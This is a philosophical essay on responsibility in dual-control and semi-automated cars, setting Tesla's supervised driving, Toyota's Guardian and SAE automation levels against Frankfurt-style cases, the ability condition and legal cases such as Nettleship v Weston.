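# Dual-control vehicles and human override in machine ethics

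## Cars with two drivers and the terms of the debate

A dual-control car is a car that two drivers can steer or brake. Driving schools have used such cars for more than a century. The English firm West of Coventry built one called the Academy between 1906 and 1908 and sold it mainly to a school in London. The learner drives while the instructor sits alongside, watches the road and the learner, and usually has a brake pedal too. The British government's guidance, *Supervise a learner driver*, allows learners on motorways only with an approved instructor and in a car with dual controls. In *A1 Dual controls Video*, Go Green Driving Instructor Training teaches trainees that dual control includes any physical action that overrides the car or the pupil's decision, even switching off an indicator, and that using the controls wrongly can be dangerous in itself.

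Philosophers and psychologists use the example of a dual-control car in which one of the two drivers is a machine. They use it to ask what it takes to be in control of something that mostly runs itself, and who is responsible when it kills someone.

### The two arrangements

In a dual-control car, a machine can replace the learner and drive under human supervision, or replace the instructor and supervise a human driver. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2020) uses "primary driver" for the human or machine that drives, and "secondary driver" for the one that monitors and may intervene. Its example of a machine as primary driver is Tesla's Autopilot, and its example of a machine as secondary driver is Toyota's Guardian.

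Autopilot is still the usual name in the academic literature, but Tesla is retiring it. The company has dropped Autopilot's steering function from new Model 3 and Model Y cars and kept the cruise control, according to InsideHook's *Tesla Is Effectively Ending its Autopilot Feature* (2026). California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla has also stopped using the name in its Californian marketing, after the regulator found it misleading. The system that now fits the example is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes, makes turns and negotiates junctions on ordinary streets. Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, tells owners that the system does not replace them as drivers and that they are responsible for the car's speed and control at all times. In October 2026 Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers'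 cars for the second quarter of 2027, but only where its Robotaxi service already operates, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026).

In a 2019 speech, Toyota contrasted Guardian with Chauffeur, its name for a system that replaces the human driver altogether. With Guardian, the human stays in control except when the system anticipates a collision, alerts the driver and applies a correction. Toyota took the idea from fighter jets, in which a flight control system turns the pilot's stick movements into something the aircraft can safely do. Similarly, Guardian nudges the car back as the driver nears the edge of what is safe. Toyota stressed that this blends human and machine control, with no on-off switch between them. Most of the thought experiments assume a moment when control passes between driver and machine, but a blended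 system may have no such moment, and both may have contributed to the angle of the wheels at impact.

Toyota has also built a test vehicle much like a driving-school car. Its Platform 2.1, from 2017, had a second working steering wheel and set of pedals on the front passenger side so that researchers could study how to pass control between a human and an automated system.

A dual-control car differs slightly from a dual-mode vehicle, in which either a person or an automated system drives and control passes between them. A Tesla is both. It is dual-mode because the owner can drive it unaided, and dual-control because the owner can still brake or steer while the automated system is on.

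### Requests and overrides

Writers on these cars often fail to distinguish three events: the machine requests that the human take over, the human overrides the machine without being asked, and the machine overrides the human. These events differ in who has to notice the danger.

In a takeover request, the machine detects that the human must resume driving, signals this, and waits. SAE International (2016), the engineers' association that publishes the industry's standard vocabulary, calls the signal a "request to intervene" and expects a system that relies on such requests to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. That may not be enough time for the human to take over.

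A Tesla driver can end the automated driving by pressing the brake or turning the wheel, without any prior signal from the car. In the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a system of this type disengages as soon as the driver asks, and the driver takes over the whole task "whenever required or desired". A human override therefore requires the supervisor to notice that something is wrong, judge that the machine is not about to deal with it, and act. A supervisor who fails to do this has not ignored a request, because the machine made none.

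The human may not notice a machine override. Toyota Research Institute filmed a demonstration in which a driver's eyes close as the car nears a curve and Guardian steers it round. In another, Guardian swerves around debris that the driver may not have seen, and keeps control until the driver can take it back. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* reports a talk in which the presenter described this handover as a further step, with the system offering control back once the driver is alert.

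A manual mode is an option that lets the human take control from the machine, whether or not there is time to use it, while an override is the act of taking control. A car could have a manual mode every time it crashes without anyone overriding the machine in any of those crashes. Much of the debate depends on this distinction, including the demand for "meaningful human control", which means enough control to keep a system responsive to human reasons and to keep some human responsible for what it does.

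### Who has to watch the road

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Most of the engineering detail is unnecessary for questions of responsibility, which depend on who has to watch the road.

At Levels 0 to 2 of driving automation, the human drives. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the levels, states that people are driving even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. Tesla's supervised system belongs at Level 2. At Level 3 the system drives, and the chart by SAE International (2021) no longer requires the human to supervise constantly, only to drive when the feature requests it. At Levels 4 and 5 the system never requires anyone to take over. As a rule of thumb for most of these cases, Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* counts a person who is expected to pay attention as still driving.

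SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines a role by what the system's design expects a person to do, whatever the person in fact does. Someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver, though a neglectful one. The level of automation therefore specifies what a supervisor is supposed to do, but not whether the supervisor can do it. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence*, published in July 2026, describes a 93-year-old customer who can now visit her son 400 miles away. A footnote requires whoever is driving to keep paying attention and be prepared to step in at any moment.

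The levels are much less useful for Guardian. SAE International excludes automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance from its scheme because they intervene only momentarily and do not change the driver's role. Guardian's brief corrections seem to fall outside the scheme for the same reason, but a system that steers for a sleeping driver until the driver wakes is harder to classify.

### Missed and bad interventions

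The literature concentrates on two ways that two drivers can fail together. In a missed intervention, the primary driver errs and the secondary driver fails to correct the error. In a bad intervention, the primary driver is right and the secondary driver overrides with a harmful action. Awad and colleagues build both cases from a car, a pedestrian and a choice between staying on course and swerving.

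| | Missed intervention | Bad intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drives, human supervises | The machine keeps the car heading for a pedestrian, and the human does not swerve into the free lane | The machine holds a safe course, and the human steers into a pedestrian |
| Human drives, machine guards | The human keeps the car heading for a pedestrian, and the machine does not swerve into the free lane | The human holds a safe course, and the machine steers into a pedestrian |

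A missed intervention involves two errors, while a bad intervention involves only one. The secondary driver also kills by acting in a bad intervention but by failing to act in a missed one. Comparing the two columns therefore doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

The word "fails" is also ambiguous. A Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man, and Tesla's own data confirm that its driver assistance was on (Lambert, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, 2026). The crash looks like a missed intervention, but it would look the same whether the supervisor had ample time to brake or none at all, and few people would judge those two supervisors alike.

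### Four kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has at least four senses in this debate, and the English case *Nettleship v Weston* helps distinguish them. According to E-Law Resources' summary, Mrs Weston was taking driving lessons from a friend, Mr Nettleship. After she turned a bend, he told her to straighten the wheel, but she panicked and did not. As the car neared the pavement, he grabbed the handbrake and tried to straighten the wheel himself, but it was too late. The car mounted the pavement and hit a lamp post, and he fractured his knee.

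Causal responsibility concerns what caused the crash. Mrs Weston's failure to straighten the wheel caused it. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes, and the answer determines whether Mr Nettleship's failure to grab the wheel sooner was also a cause. Machines can clearly be causally responsible for a crash, as ice on the road can.

Role responsibility concerns what each person was there to do. She was there to drive, and he was there to watch and correct her. They had these duties before anything went wrong, and neither could escape a duty by neglecting it.

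Moral responsibility here means deserving blame. A beginner who panics may deserve very little, and an instructor who reacted as fast as anyone could may deserve none. It is unclear what it would mean for a machine to deserve blame. Awad and colleagues asked people to rate how blameworthy a car was, but concede that the answers might concern the company behind the car. The answers might also express no moral judgement, as when someone blames a forest fire for driving people from their homes.

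Legal responsibility is what a court will enforce, and it may make a person with little moral blame pay. A criminal court had already convicted Mrs Weston, a learner, of careless driving when Mr Nettleship sued her. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held her to the same standard as a qualified driver. According to LawTeacher's *Nettleship v Weston*, it also held the two jointly responsible and halved his damages. Obiter Ratio's *Nettleship v Weston* reports that Lord Denning, one of the judges, thought it better for the insured driver to bear the loss, even when that driver was not morally at fault.

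An override can also change each person's role. In *OS KB Ltd v KS NS* (2023), a case before New Zealand's Disputes Tribunal, one person had taken the steering wheel from another and was telling her how to use the pedals when the car crashed. The tribunal found that the person holding the wheel was in control. It considered separately whether each of them had taken reasonable care and how they should share the liability.

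If a machine replaces Mrs Weston and the rest of the lesson stays the same, the car still fails to straighten and hits the lamp post. Mr Nettleship still has the job of watching, but there is no longer a human driver whom a court could convict and an insurer could cover. The remaining candidates for responsibility are Mr Nettleship, who has his hand on the brake, and, less directly, the company that made the machine. If neither deserves to be held responsible, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm caused by an automated system for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

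### Changing one feature at a time

That substitution is the basic method of the thought experiments. The author keeps the road, the speed and the death the same and changes one feature of the crash. This might be whether a machine or a person was driving, whether the supervisor had a brake pedal, or whether the pedestrian was in view for ten seconds or half a second. If the verdict changes too, the feature matters, at least to the person giving the verdict. Philosophers use such pairs of cases to test a principle, while psychologists give the different versions to different groups of people and compare the answers.

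Suppose an experiment compares a car that a human drives and a machine supervises with one that a machine drives and a human supervises. Both drivers differ between the two cars, so a difference in blame could come from either change. To change one driver at a time, Awad and colleagues added two cars that nobody sells, one with two human drivers and one with two machine drivers. Going from two machines to a machine with a human supervisor changes only the secondary driver. Each participant read about one type of car, in both a missed and a bad intervention, and rated each driver's blame separately from how far that driver had caused the death.

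Even when a scenario replaces a human driver with a machine and changes nothing else, readers may assume that the machine reacts faster than a person or never looks away, and their judgments then reflect those assumptions too. Awad and colleagues asked participants how competent they thought each driver was, which reveals at least some of these assumptions.

Time is the hardest feature to isolate. Their paper's definition of a missed intervention includes a free lane to swerve into but does not specify how long the secondary driver had to use it. A supervisor with half a second has the same pedals, role and manual mode as one with ten seconds, but cannot use them in time.

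## Whether responsibility requires the power to do otherwise

A supervisor who had half a second to brake can argue that she could not have stopped the car. Her excuse relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Until about fifty years ago, both sides in the debate over free will and determinism usually took this principle for granted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020). Blaming people for what they could not avoid seems unfair, and it is hard to see how anyone could have a duty to do the impossible.

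The supervisor needs only a narrower principle, the ability condition, under which a person is to blame for failing to prevent a harm only if they were able to prevent it. Someone could reject the general principle for actions but keep the ability condition for omissions. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether that combination makes sense.

### Two cars turning right

John Martin Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997) describes a driver who wants to turn right in a car that works properly. He signals, turns the wheel and guides the car to the right. If he had decided to go left, the car would have gone left.

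Fischer then supposes that the steering is broken, so that any attempt to turn another way would send the car to the right, along the path it actually takes. The driver doesn't know this. He only tries to turn right, so the steering works normally and he does just what he did in the working car.

The driver has what Fischer calls guidance control in both the working car and the one with broken steering, because he actually steers the car in response to his own reasons. Only the working car also gives him regulative control, which is guidance control plus the power to do otherwise. In a footnote, Fischer replaces the broken steering with an instructor in a dual-control car. The learner turns right and the instructor does nothing, but the instructor would have made the car go right if the learner had shown any inclination to go elsewhere. Fischer thinks this version has the same implications.

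He concludes that responsibility for an action requires only guidance control. If the driver turns right in order to run someone over, few people would excuse him on learning that the steering was broken or that a malicious instructor had been ready to grab the wheel.

Fischer has to explain what counts as guiding a car, because a driver whose arm jerks during a seizure may also send it to the right. His definition, which other writers later applied to automated systems, has two requirements. First, the action must come from the person's own "mechanism", or roughly their own way of deciding, which rules out secret hypnosis. Second, the mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons. To test this, Fischer keeps the way of deciding the same and varies the reasons. The person must recognise reasons in a coherent pattern and, in at least one possible situation, act on a reason to do otherwise.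 He does not require people to act on every sufficient reason, which weak-willed people fail to do.

### The intervener who never intervenes

The driver of the broken car still has some alternatives. He could have decided to go left and turned the wheel that way, even though the car would have gone right. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, concedes this and compares the driver to John Locke's man who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. The man could at least have tried the door. A defender of the principle of alternative possibilities can therefore reply that the driver is responsible because he could have tried to turn left.

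Harry Frankfurt had already tried to rule out this reply in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, and will intervene only if Jones is about to decide against the action. He would then force the decision he wants, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating Jones's brain. Jones decides to perform the action for his own reasons, so Black does not intervene. Jones could not have decided otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.

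Philosophers call Black a counterfactual intervener, because he would have intervened if things had gone differently. Frankfurt argues that Black's presence does not explain what Jones did, since Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons without him. "I couldn't help it" normally works as an excuse because listeners take it to explain the action, but it does not explain Jones's action. Frankfurt therefore proposed that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only because* they could not have done otherwise. He added that a machine, or natural forces with no will, could take Black's place.

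Black needs to know what Jones is about to decide. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) gives Black a device in Jones's brain that detects a neural pattern just before Jones chooses how to vote. If the pattern indicated a Republican vote, the device would make Jones choose the Democrat. Critics object that Jones still had an alternative, because he could have shown the pattern for a Republican vote.

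In the alternative case, Jones would show the pattern involuntarily, and the device would then produce his vote. Fischer calls this a "flicker of freedom" and thinks it far too slight to ground responsibility. If Jones had no alternatives, he would not be responsible by the critics' own standard. Fischer finds it incredible that adding a possible course of events in which Jones does not act freely could make him responsible for what he actually does, and compares the idea to alchemy.

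Michael McKenna, Keith Wyma and Michael Otsuka have looked for a more substantial alternative. As Fischer reports their view, Jones could have avoided responsibility, since the vote would not have been his own if the device had produced it. Wyma remembers learning to ride a bicycle while his father ran alongside, ready to hold him up if he faltered. He could not have fallen, but he thinks the ride was his own achievement because he could have wobbled enough to need holding. Fischer replies that Jones would have escaped responsibility only by accident, without choosing to. This reply is good when the intervener is secret, but weaker for a dual-control car, where the learner knows that the instructor is there and can let go of the wheel on purpose.

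### Failing to act

Jones's vote and the driver's turn are actions, but a supervisor who does not brake while the machine hits a pedestrian is omitting to act. Fischer's examples of omissions seem to support the ability condition, which holds that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise.

In "Hero", Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea and rescues her. If he had considered leaving her, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water. He deserves praise, although he could not have done otherwise. In "Sloth", John sees a struggling child, believes he could easily save her, and decides not to bother. The child drowns one second later, so no rescue could have succeeded. In "Shark" there is more time, but sharks would have eaten John on the way. In both of John's cases, Fischer thinks he may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not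 for failing to save the child. "Sloth" is close to the case of a supervisor with half a second to brake, except that she may realise how little time she has.

Fischer had earlier argued in *Responsibility and Failure* that a person can be responsible for doing something unavoidable, but not for failing to do something impossible.

Fischer (1997) quotes counterexamples from three philosophers. Frankfurt agreed that John is not responsible in Shark, but denied that his inability to save the child is the reason. In Frankfurt's version there are no sharks, but if John had started to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have overwhelmed him. John never considers it. He still could not have saved the child, but he now seems responsible for not saving her. Randolph Clarke described Sam, who forgets a promise to babysit. A scientist monitoring Sam's thoughts would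 have stopped him from remembering, but never needed to. Clarke holds Sam responsible for not turning up.

Alison McIntyre compared two versions of a case in which a forest ranger decides not to light a backfire to stop a forest fire. In one, the ranger's fuel has leaked away and the matches are wet. In the other, the fuel and matches are fine, but a neurologist would have prevented any decision to use them. The ranger could not have stopped the fire in either version, yet McIntyre blames the ranger for the damage only when the equipment works. In that version, the ranger would have succeeded if they had decided to act and tried.

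The difference seems to come from what each obstacle would have prevented. Sharks and wet matches would have kept an attempt from succeeding, while the neurologist would have prevented the decision to make one.

Fischer's solution in 1997 was to give up the asymmetry and require guidance control for omissions as well as actions. He distinguished simple omissions from complex ones. A simple omission is a failure to move one's body in some way, such as not pressing a pedal. The person has guidance control of it if it comes from their own reasons-responsive mechanism. Fischer takes this to be the mechanism that produced what the person did instead, such as John's walking on along the beach.

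A complex omission, such as failing to save a child, also depends on the world outside the body. It further requires that a different movement would have led to a different outcome. When testing this, Fischer assumes that no "triggering events" occur beyond those that actually occurred. Such an event would start a new causal chain leading to the same outcome, as a lightning strike can start the chain that destroys a house.

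John lacks guidance control in Shark because the sharks were already in the water and the child would have drowned whatever he did. He has it in Frankfurt's version because the irresistible desire never arose, and so played no part in his decision, and the child would have lived if he had swum out to her. Fischer can therefore separate the two cases without asking what John was able to do.

McIntyre objected that this makes people responsible for too much. In McIntyre's example, a guest at a meeting of entomologists declines a dish of fried crickets without looking at them closely. To accept, she would have had to take a closer look, which would have revolted her so much that she could not have chosen to eat any. On Fischer's account she is responsible for not eating the crickets, even though, as she actually is, nothing could have got her to eat them. Fischer accepts this because revulsion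 did not influence her refusal, and he thinks responsibility depends on how she came to her decision, not on what other options she had.

### A disconnected brake override

Suppose a machine is driving and its supervisor sees a pedestrian ahead with ten seconds to spare. She believes that pressing the brake will stop the car, but she doesn't care enough to press it. Unknown to her, a mechanic has disconnected the brake override, so the pedal does nothing. The car kills the pedestrian.

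She could have decided to brake, and she could have pressed the pedal. On all the main accounts, she can therefore be responsible for deciding not to brake and for not pressing the pedal. The accounts differ on whether she is also responsible for failing to stop the car.

The ability condition excuses her from that, because she could not have stopped the car. Fischer's 1997 account excuses her too, because the car would have hit the pedestrian whether or not she moved her foot. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, asks instead whether she could have stopped the car if she had intended to. She could not have, so Clarke also excuses her, unless she was responsible for what prevented her from stopping it, for example because she had disconnected the override herself.

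Taylor Cyr, in *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, defends a view on which the supervisor is responsible for failing to stop the car. If Black is irrelevant to Jones's responsibility because he had no influence on Jones, then the disconnected override is irrelevant to the supervisor's responsibility for the same reason. Cyr suggests that people excuse John in Shark because the case resembles everyday ones in which an inability explains the failure, as when robbers hold a bank customer at gunpoint and keep him from pressing an alarm button. The supervisor's inability does not explain her failure, so it would be disingenuous of her to tell the pedestrian's family that the brake would not have worked anyway.

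Small changes to the example reveal further differences between the accounts. The table shows whether, under each account, the supervisor is responsible for failing to stop the car. In every version, she decides for her own reasons not to brake.

| The situation, unknown to the supervisor | Ability condition | Fischer in 1997 | Clarke | Cyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The override is already disconnected | No | No | No | Yes |
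| The override works, but an engineer would cut it if she reached for the pedal | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The override is disconnected, but an engineer would restore it if she reached for the pedal | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The override works, but she would freeze if she began to consider braking | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fischer's answers about the engineer follow from his rule on triggering events. Because the engineer never intervened, Fischer assumes no intervention, even where one would have saved the pedestrian. Clarke, who discusses versions of these cases with sharks in a pen, thinks both answers are wrong. For him, responsibility depends on whether a supervisor who tried to stop the car would have succeeded. He also doubts that Fischer's rule works for simple omissions. If steel bars had trapped the supervisor's foot without her noticing, she would plainly not be responsible for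 failing to move it, but Fischer's account seems to imply that she could be.

Jeremy Byrd (2007), in *Moral responsibility and omissions*, tries to repair the account by arguing that only a rational agent can fill Black's role. This would distinguish Fischer's case of the instructor, who is a rational agent, from his case of the broken steering. The supervisor's responsibility could then depend on whether an engineer or a program would have cut the brake. That is hard to accept, and Clarke thinks it should make no difference whether a person or a machine would have intervened.

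Philip Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, argues that none of these distinctions holds up. He moves from Shark to Hero in small steps. First, the sharks are in a pen that an evil observer would open if John tried to help. Then there are no sharks, but the observer would stop John from deciding to help. Finally, a benevolent observer would make John save the child if he seriously considered not doing so, but John saves her without any intervention. Swenson finds no step that could change whether John is responsible. So if John is not responsible for the failed rescue in Shark, he is not responsible for the successful one either, and Frankfurt's case against the principle of alternative possibilities is weakened.

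Clarke's test would block the argument at the step where the observer interferes with John's decision. Swenson objects that the test gives odd results in a case where Black would step in only after Jones formed an intention to vote for the other candidate. Most people persuaded by Frankfurt would still hold Jones responsible for voting as he did. But on Clarke's test, Jones is not responsible for refraining from voting for the other candidate, even though he knew he was doing both at once.

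Cyr accepts Swenson's steps but argues in the opposite direction, from John's responsibility in Hero to his responsibility in Shark. The choice between the two directions depends on which judgement seems more secure. Swenson trusts the judgement about Shark more, partly because sharks are more realistic than devices in brains. Cyr cites Cova's *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Explanation Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2017) as evidence that people's intuitions about Shark are mixed.

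Cyr also argues from determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Many philosophers think determinism would leave nobody able to do otherwise. Cyr reports that by 2017 Fischer had returned to a limited asymmetry, on which responsibility requires the power to do otherwise only for complex omissions. If determinism were true and removed this power, then on this view people would be responsible for running someone over but never for failing to stop at a stop sign. Cyr thinks nobody who wants responsibility to be compatible with determinism should accept this. The objection does not apply to someone who thinks determinism leaves people's ordinary abilities intact, including the ability to press a working brake.

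The practical disagreement may be smaller than it looks in the table. In later work that Cyr describes, Swenson argues that John is just as blameworthy with the sharks as without them, but for fewer things. If Swenson is right, the supervisor with the disconnected override is not to blame for the death, but she is just as blameworthy as she would be if the override worked. Cyr doubts that Swenson's argument succeeds.

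These supervisors all decide not to brake, but one who is looking at her phone may not decide anything. Clarke discusses a similar case, in which a man means to buy milk on the way home and forgets. If the shop had none, he is not responsible for failing to buy it, though he may be responsible for not trying. If the shop had milk, many philosophers would trace his responsibility to something he did earlier. Clarke suspects that the man could be directly responsible, as long as he could still have formed the intention and nothing untoward made him forget. On the more common view, the distracted supervisor is to blame only if she was at fault earlier, for instance in picking up the phone, whereas on Clarke's view it may be enough that she could have braked and didn't.

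## The view that the person who can override is responsible

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the Tesla. Tesla expressed sympathy but emphasised that its customer is "always in control and responsible". Three months earlier, a Google test car had run into a bus, and Google had accepted some of the responsibility. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, contrasts the two responses. Tesla's response relies on the rule that whoever could have overridden the machine is responsible for what it did. There is a serious case for this rule, even though it is convenient for manufacturers.

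### Why the supervisor seems responsible

The supervisor is the only moral agent in the car. Nyholm grants that an automated car is a kind of agent, since it pursues a destination and follows traffic rules. But it cannot discuss its reasons, answer criticism or take responsibility, so if anyone in the car deserves blame, it must be the human.

The supervisor also accepted the job. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown cannot excuse herself by saying that nobody else on the beach went in either. The supervisor is in much the same position if she bought the car, read that she must watch the road, and switched the system on. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) objects that manufacturers created this role by putting the cars on the market, and that drivers take it on without strong training or a clear definition of it. This weakens the comparison, since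 lifeguards train for their work, but the supervisor still has the duty because every licensed driver knows roughly what watching the road means.

Her defenders have more trouble answering the point that she had the last chance to prevent the death. The engineers had to anticipate dangers long in advance, whereas she could see the pedestrian. Story (2022), in *Driving with the Machine*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difference, arguing that designers are often the better candidates for blame because they have time to think and drivers do not.

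Holding the person who can override responsible may also make her watch the road more carefully. In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) describe a hypothetical case in which automated cars cut accidents by 15 percent, and requiring drivers to watch and intervene cuts deaths by another 15 percent. In a country with 32,000 road deaths a year, the second reduction would save at least 4,000 lives, so drivers would seem to have a moral obligation to watch. But this is an argument about making roads safer. It can't show that a supervisor deserves blame, because it could justify punishing her even if she watched as well as anyone could, as long as that kept others alert.

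### A duty to intervene

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin ask whether the law may give users of automated cars a duty to watch and intervene, and hold them liable when they fail. Under such a duty, users could not sleep on the way home or send the car off to park itself, and people unable to drive would gain nothing. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin still think the duty is fair if cars with a watching human have fewer accidents than cars without one, and if it covers only dangers that the driver could reasonably have anticipated and reacted to in time.

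They doubt that this will remain true as the cars improve. A human driver who is about to cause an accident may look tired or distracted, but an automated car may give no such sign. Supervisors may also override a car that was doing nothing wrong, and these needless interventions could eventually cause more accidents than the useful ones prevent.

Boredom also makes it hard for a driver to stay ready to override. German cars had about one accident involving injury for every 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suppose that a safer automated car might have one every 2 million. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would take about 133 years to cover that distance, and would have to concentrate throughout to be ready for a single accident.

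Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider blaming people a form of defamation if those people typically cannot intervene in time. They borrow the idea from the legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, who argue that the state, by convicting someone, tells the public that the person did wrong, and so must get it right. If the state convicts a driver of killing someone through inattention when paying attention would not have prevented the death, it tells the public something false about her.

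The two accept the duty as an interim solution while the technology develops, although Nyholm describes them as rejecting it altogether. Their doubts concern cars that drive at least as safely as the average person. The duty may be fair only for people who supervise bad systems, because a system that makes a visible mistake on every trip gives its supervisor practice and a reason to watch.

### Paying for a risk without being to blame

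For cars whose users cannot usefully intervene, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider making users responsible for the risk they take by using a car at all. One option is to hold users personally responsible if their own car crashes. This resembles the usual treatment of careless drivers. Most people regard driving a little too fast as a small fault if nothing happens and a grave one if a child runs into the road and is killed, although the difference is a matter of luck.

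The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks luck can increase a driver's blame in this way only if the driver did something wrong. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is completely without fault, because everyone who drives knowingly endangers other people. Fault comes in degrees, and they find it absurd that luck should make no difference to a faultless driver but an enormous difference to one who is slightly at fault. They therefore reject this option.

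They prefer to spread the responsibility over all users. The person whose car killed someone took the same risk as everyone else with such a car, so all of them should pay for the harm through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps partly based on mileage. Nyholm objects that this may leave what John Danaher calls a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but no one is suitable to punish. That may well happen, but the wish to punish does not make anyone guilty.

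In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen gives another reason to separate owing compensation from being to blame. He discusses Jeff McMahan's example of a conscientious driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control in freak circumstances and heads for a pedestrian. The driver deserves no criticism, but he knowingly chose to do something that could endanger others, so if either he or the pedestrian has to suffer, it is fairer that he does. By similar reasoning, a car's owner might owe compensation for a crash that no supervisor could have prevented.

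### Supervising a partner

Nyholm bases the supervisor's responsibility on her working relationship with the car. A child playing with toys while a parent watches is acting alone. But if the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure the job is done properly, they are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. Nyholm thinks an automated car is like the child raking leaves, because people choose where the car goes and what rules it follows.

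Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The adult is responsible for the robbery. Nyholm thinks a human who supervises a car on Autopilot, and would take over if necessary, is responsible for its driving in the same way.

The adult intended the robbery, however, whereas the supervisor may have intended only an ordinary trip. Nyholm also stipulates that the supervisor *would* take over if necessary, which assumes that she can. He thinks the supervisor can be someone other than the person in the seat. If a manufacturer monitors its cars and keeps updating them to drive as it thinks they should, he holds the people who make and update them mainly responsible.

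Nyholm suggests identifying the responsible person by asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose preferences about driving style it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands how it works. In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, De Jong (2019) replies that different people may fit these descriptions. In a supervised Tesla, the driver can stop the car, but the company decides how it drives and understands it better. De Jong adds that a driver and a programmer may each work with the car but not with each other, so it can remain unclear who is responsible for what.

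In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) denies that the supervisor and the car act together. He tests Nyholm's claim against Michael Bratman's theory of joint action, which he considers the most favourable to it. On that theory, two people go for a walk together only if each intends that *they* go for a walk, each intends to do so through plans that fit together, and both know all this. But a passenger may simply intend to use the car to get home, and the car can do its job without any intention about what the two of them will do.

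Köhler compares the car to a police dog. The trainer must make the dog controllable and warn its handler of the risks, and the handler must keep it from harming bystanders. Either can be responsible if they neglect these duties or knowingly take too great a risk. This is less demanding than Nyholm's account. A partner in a robbery shares the blame however carefully she supervised, but a handler who took every precaution with a reliable dog may not be to blame when it bites someone.

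### Sharing the reins

Story's argument that the supervisor is responsible comes from a ride around San Luis Obispo with a former student, Charlie, whose Tesla was running a test version of Full Self-Driving. The system, which Charlie calls Ego, drove jerkily, stopped abruptly in intersections and passed within inches of obstacles. Charlie grabbed the wheel when it did something egregious. Story concluded that Charlie and Ego were driving together.

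People who act together often share praise or blame for what their partners do. If one member of a medical team saves a patient, for example, colleagues who supported that work may deserve some of the praise. Because Charlie can be morally responsible and Ego cannot, Story finds it natural to hold Charlie responsible for the whole drive, even though he does not fully control it. Charlie is then subject to moral luck, because what he is to blame for depends partly on what Ego happens to do.

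Story's earlier work suggests that this comparison has limits. In *Interpersonal Moral Luck and Normative Entanglement* (2019), he describes Robin, who parks a getaway car near a bank and then leaves for the countryside, where her accomplices cannot reach her. She shares the blame for a robbery only if they go ahead. Story argues that Robin's luck is distinctive because her accomplices' actions are themselves open to moral judgement. Ego's actions are not, so Ego is less like an accomplice than like a child who steps in front of a drunk driver. Charlie's luck therefore looks like the ordinary kind that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin refuse to count against him.

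Even if luck matters, it may not affect how blameworthy Charlie is. Collins and de Haan argue in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* that luck widens the range of things that members of a group are to blame for, but that each member mostly controls how much blame they deserve. If the same is true of Charlie, he would be about as blameworthy for ignoring the road if Ego had hit nobody.

Story cautiously concludes that the supervisor is to blame at least when her negligence leads to a crash that would not otherwise have happened. He thinks a blameless supervisor should still feel a special regret about having taken the car out, and might apologise or make amends where a bystander would not. Charlie told Story that he would feel completely responsible if he hit someone while not paying attention, and probably at least mostly responsible if he had been paying attention. That is to Charlie's credit,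 but people can feel responsible for things that were not their fault.

### Testing the view against the ability condition

The case for holding the supervisor responsible mostly assumes that she meets the ability condition, meaning that she could have prevented the death. As the only moral agent in the car, she is the only one there who could be to blame, but perhaps nobody there is. Her job gives her a duty to brake, but only when she can. If she had half a second, she did not really have a last chance to prevent the death, and no threat of punishment would have made her brake in time.

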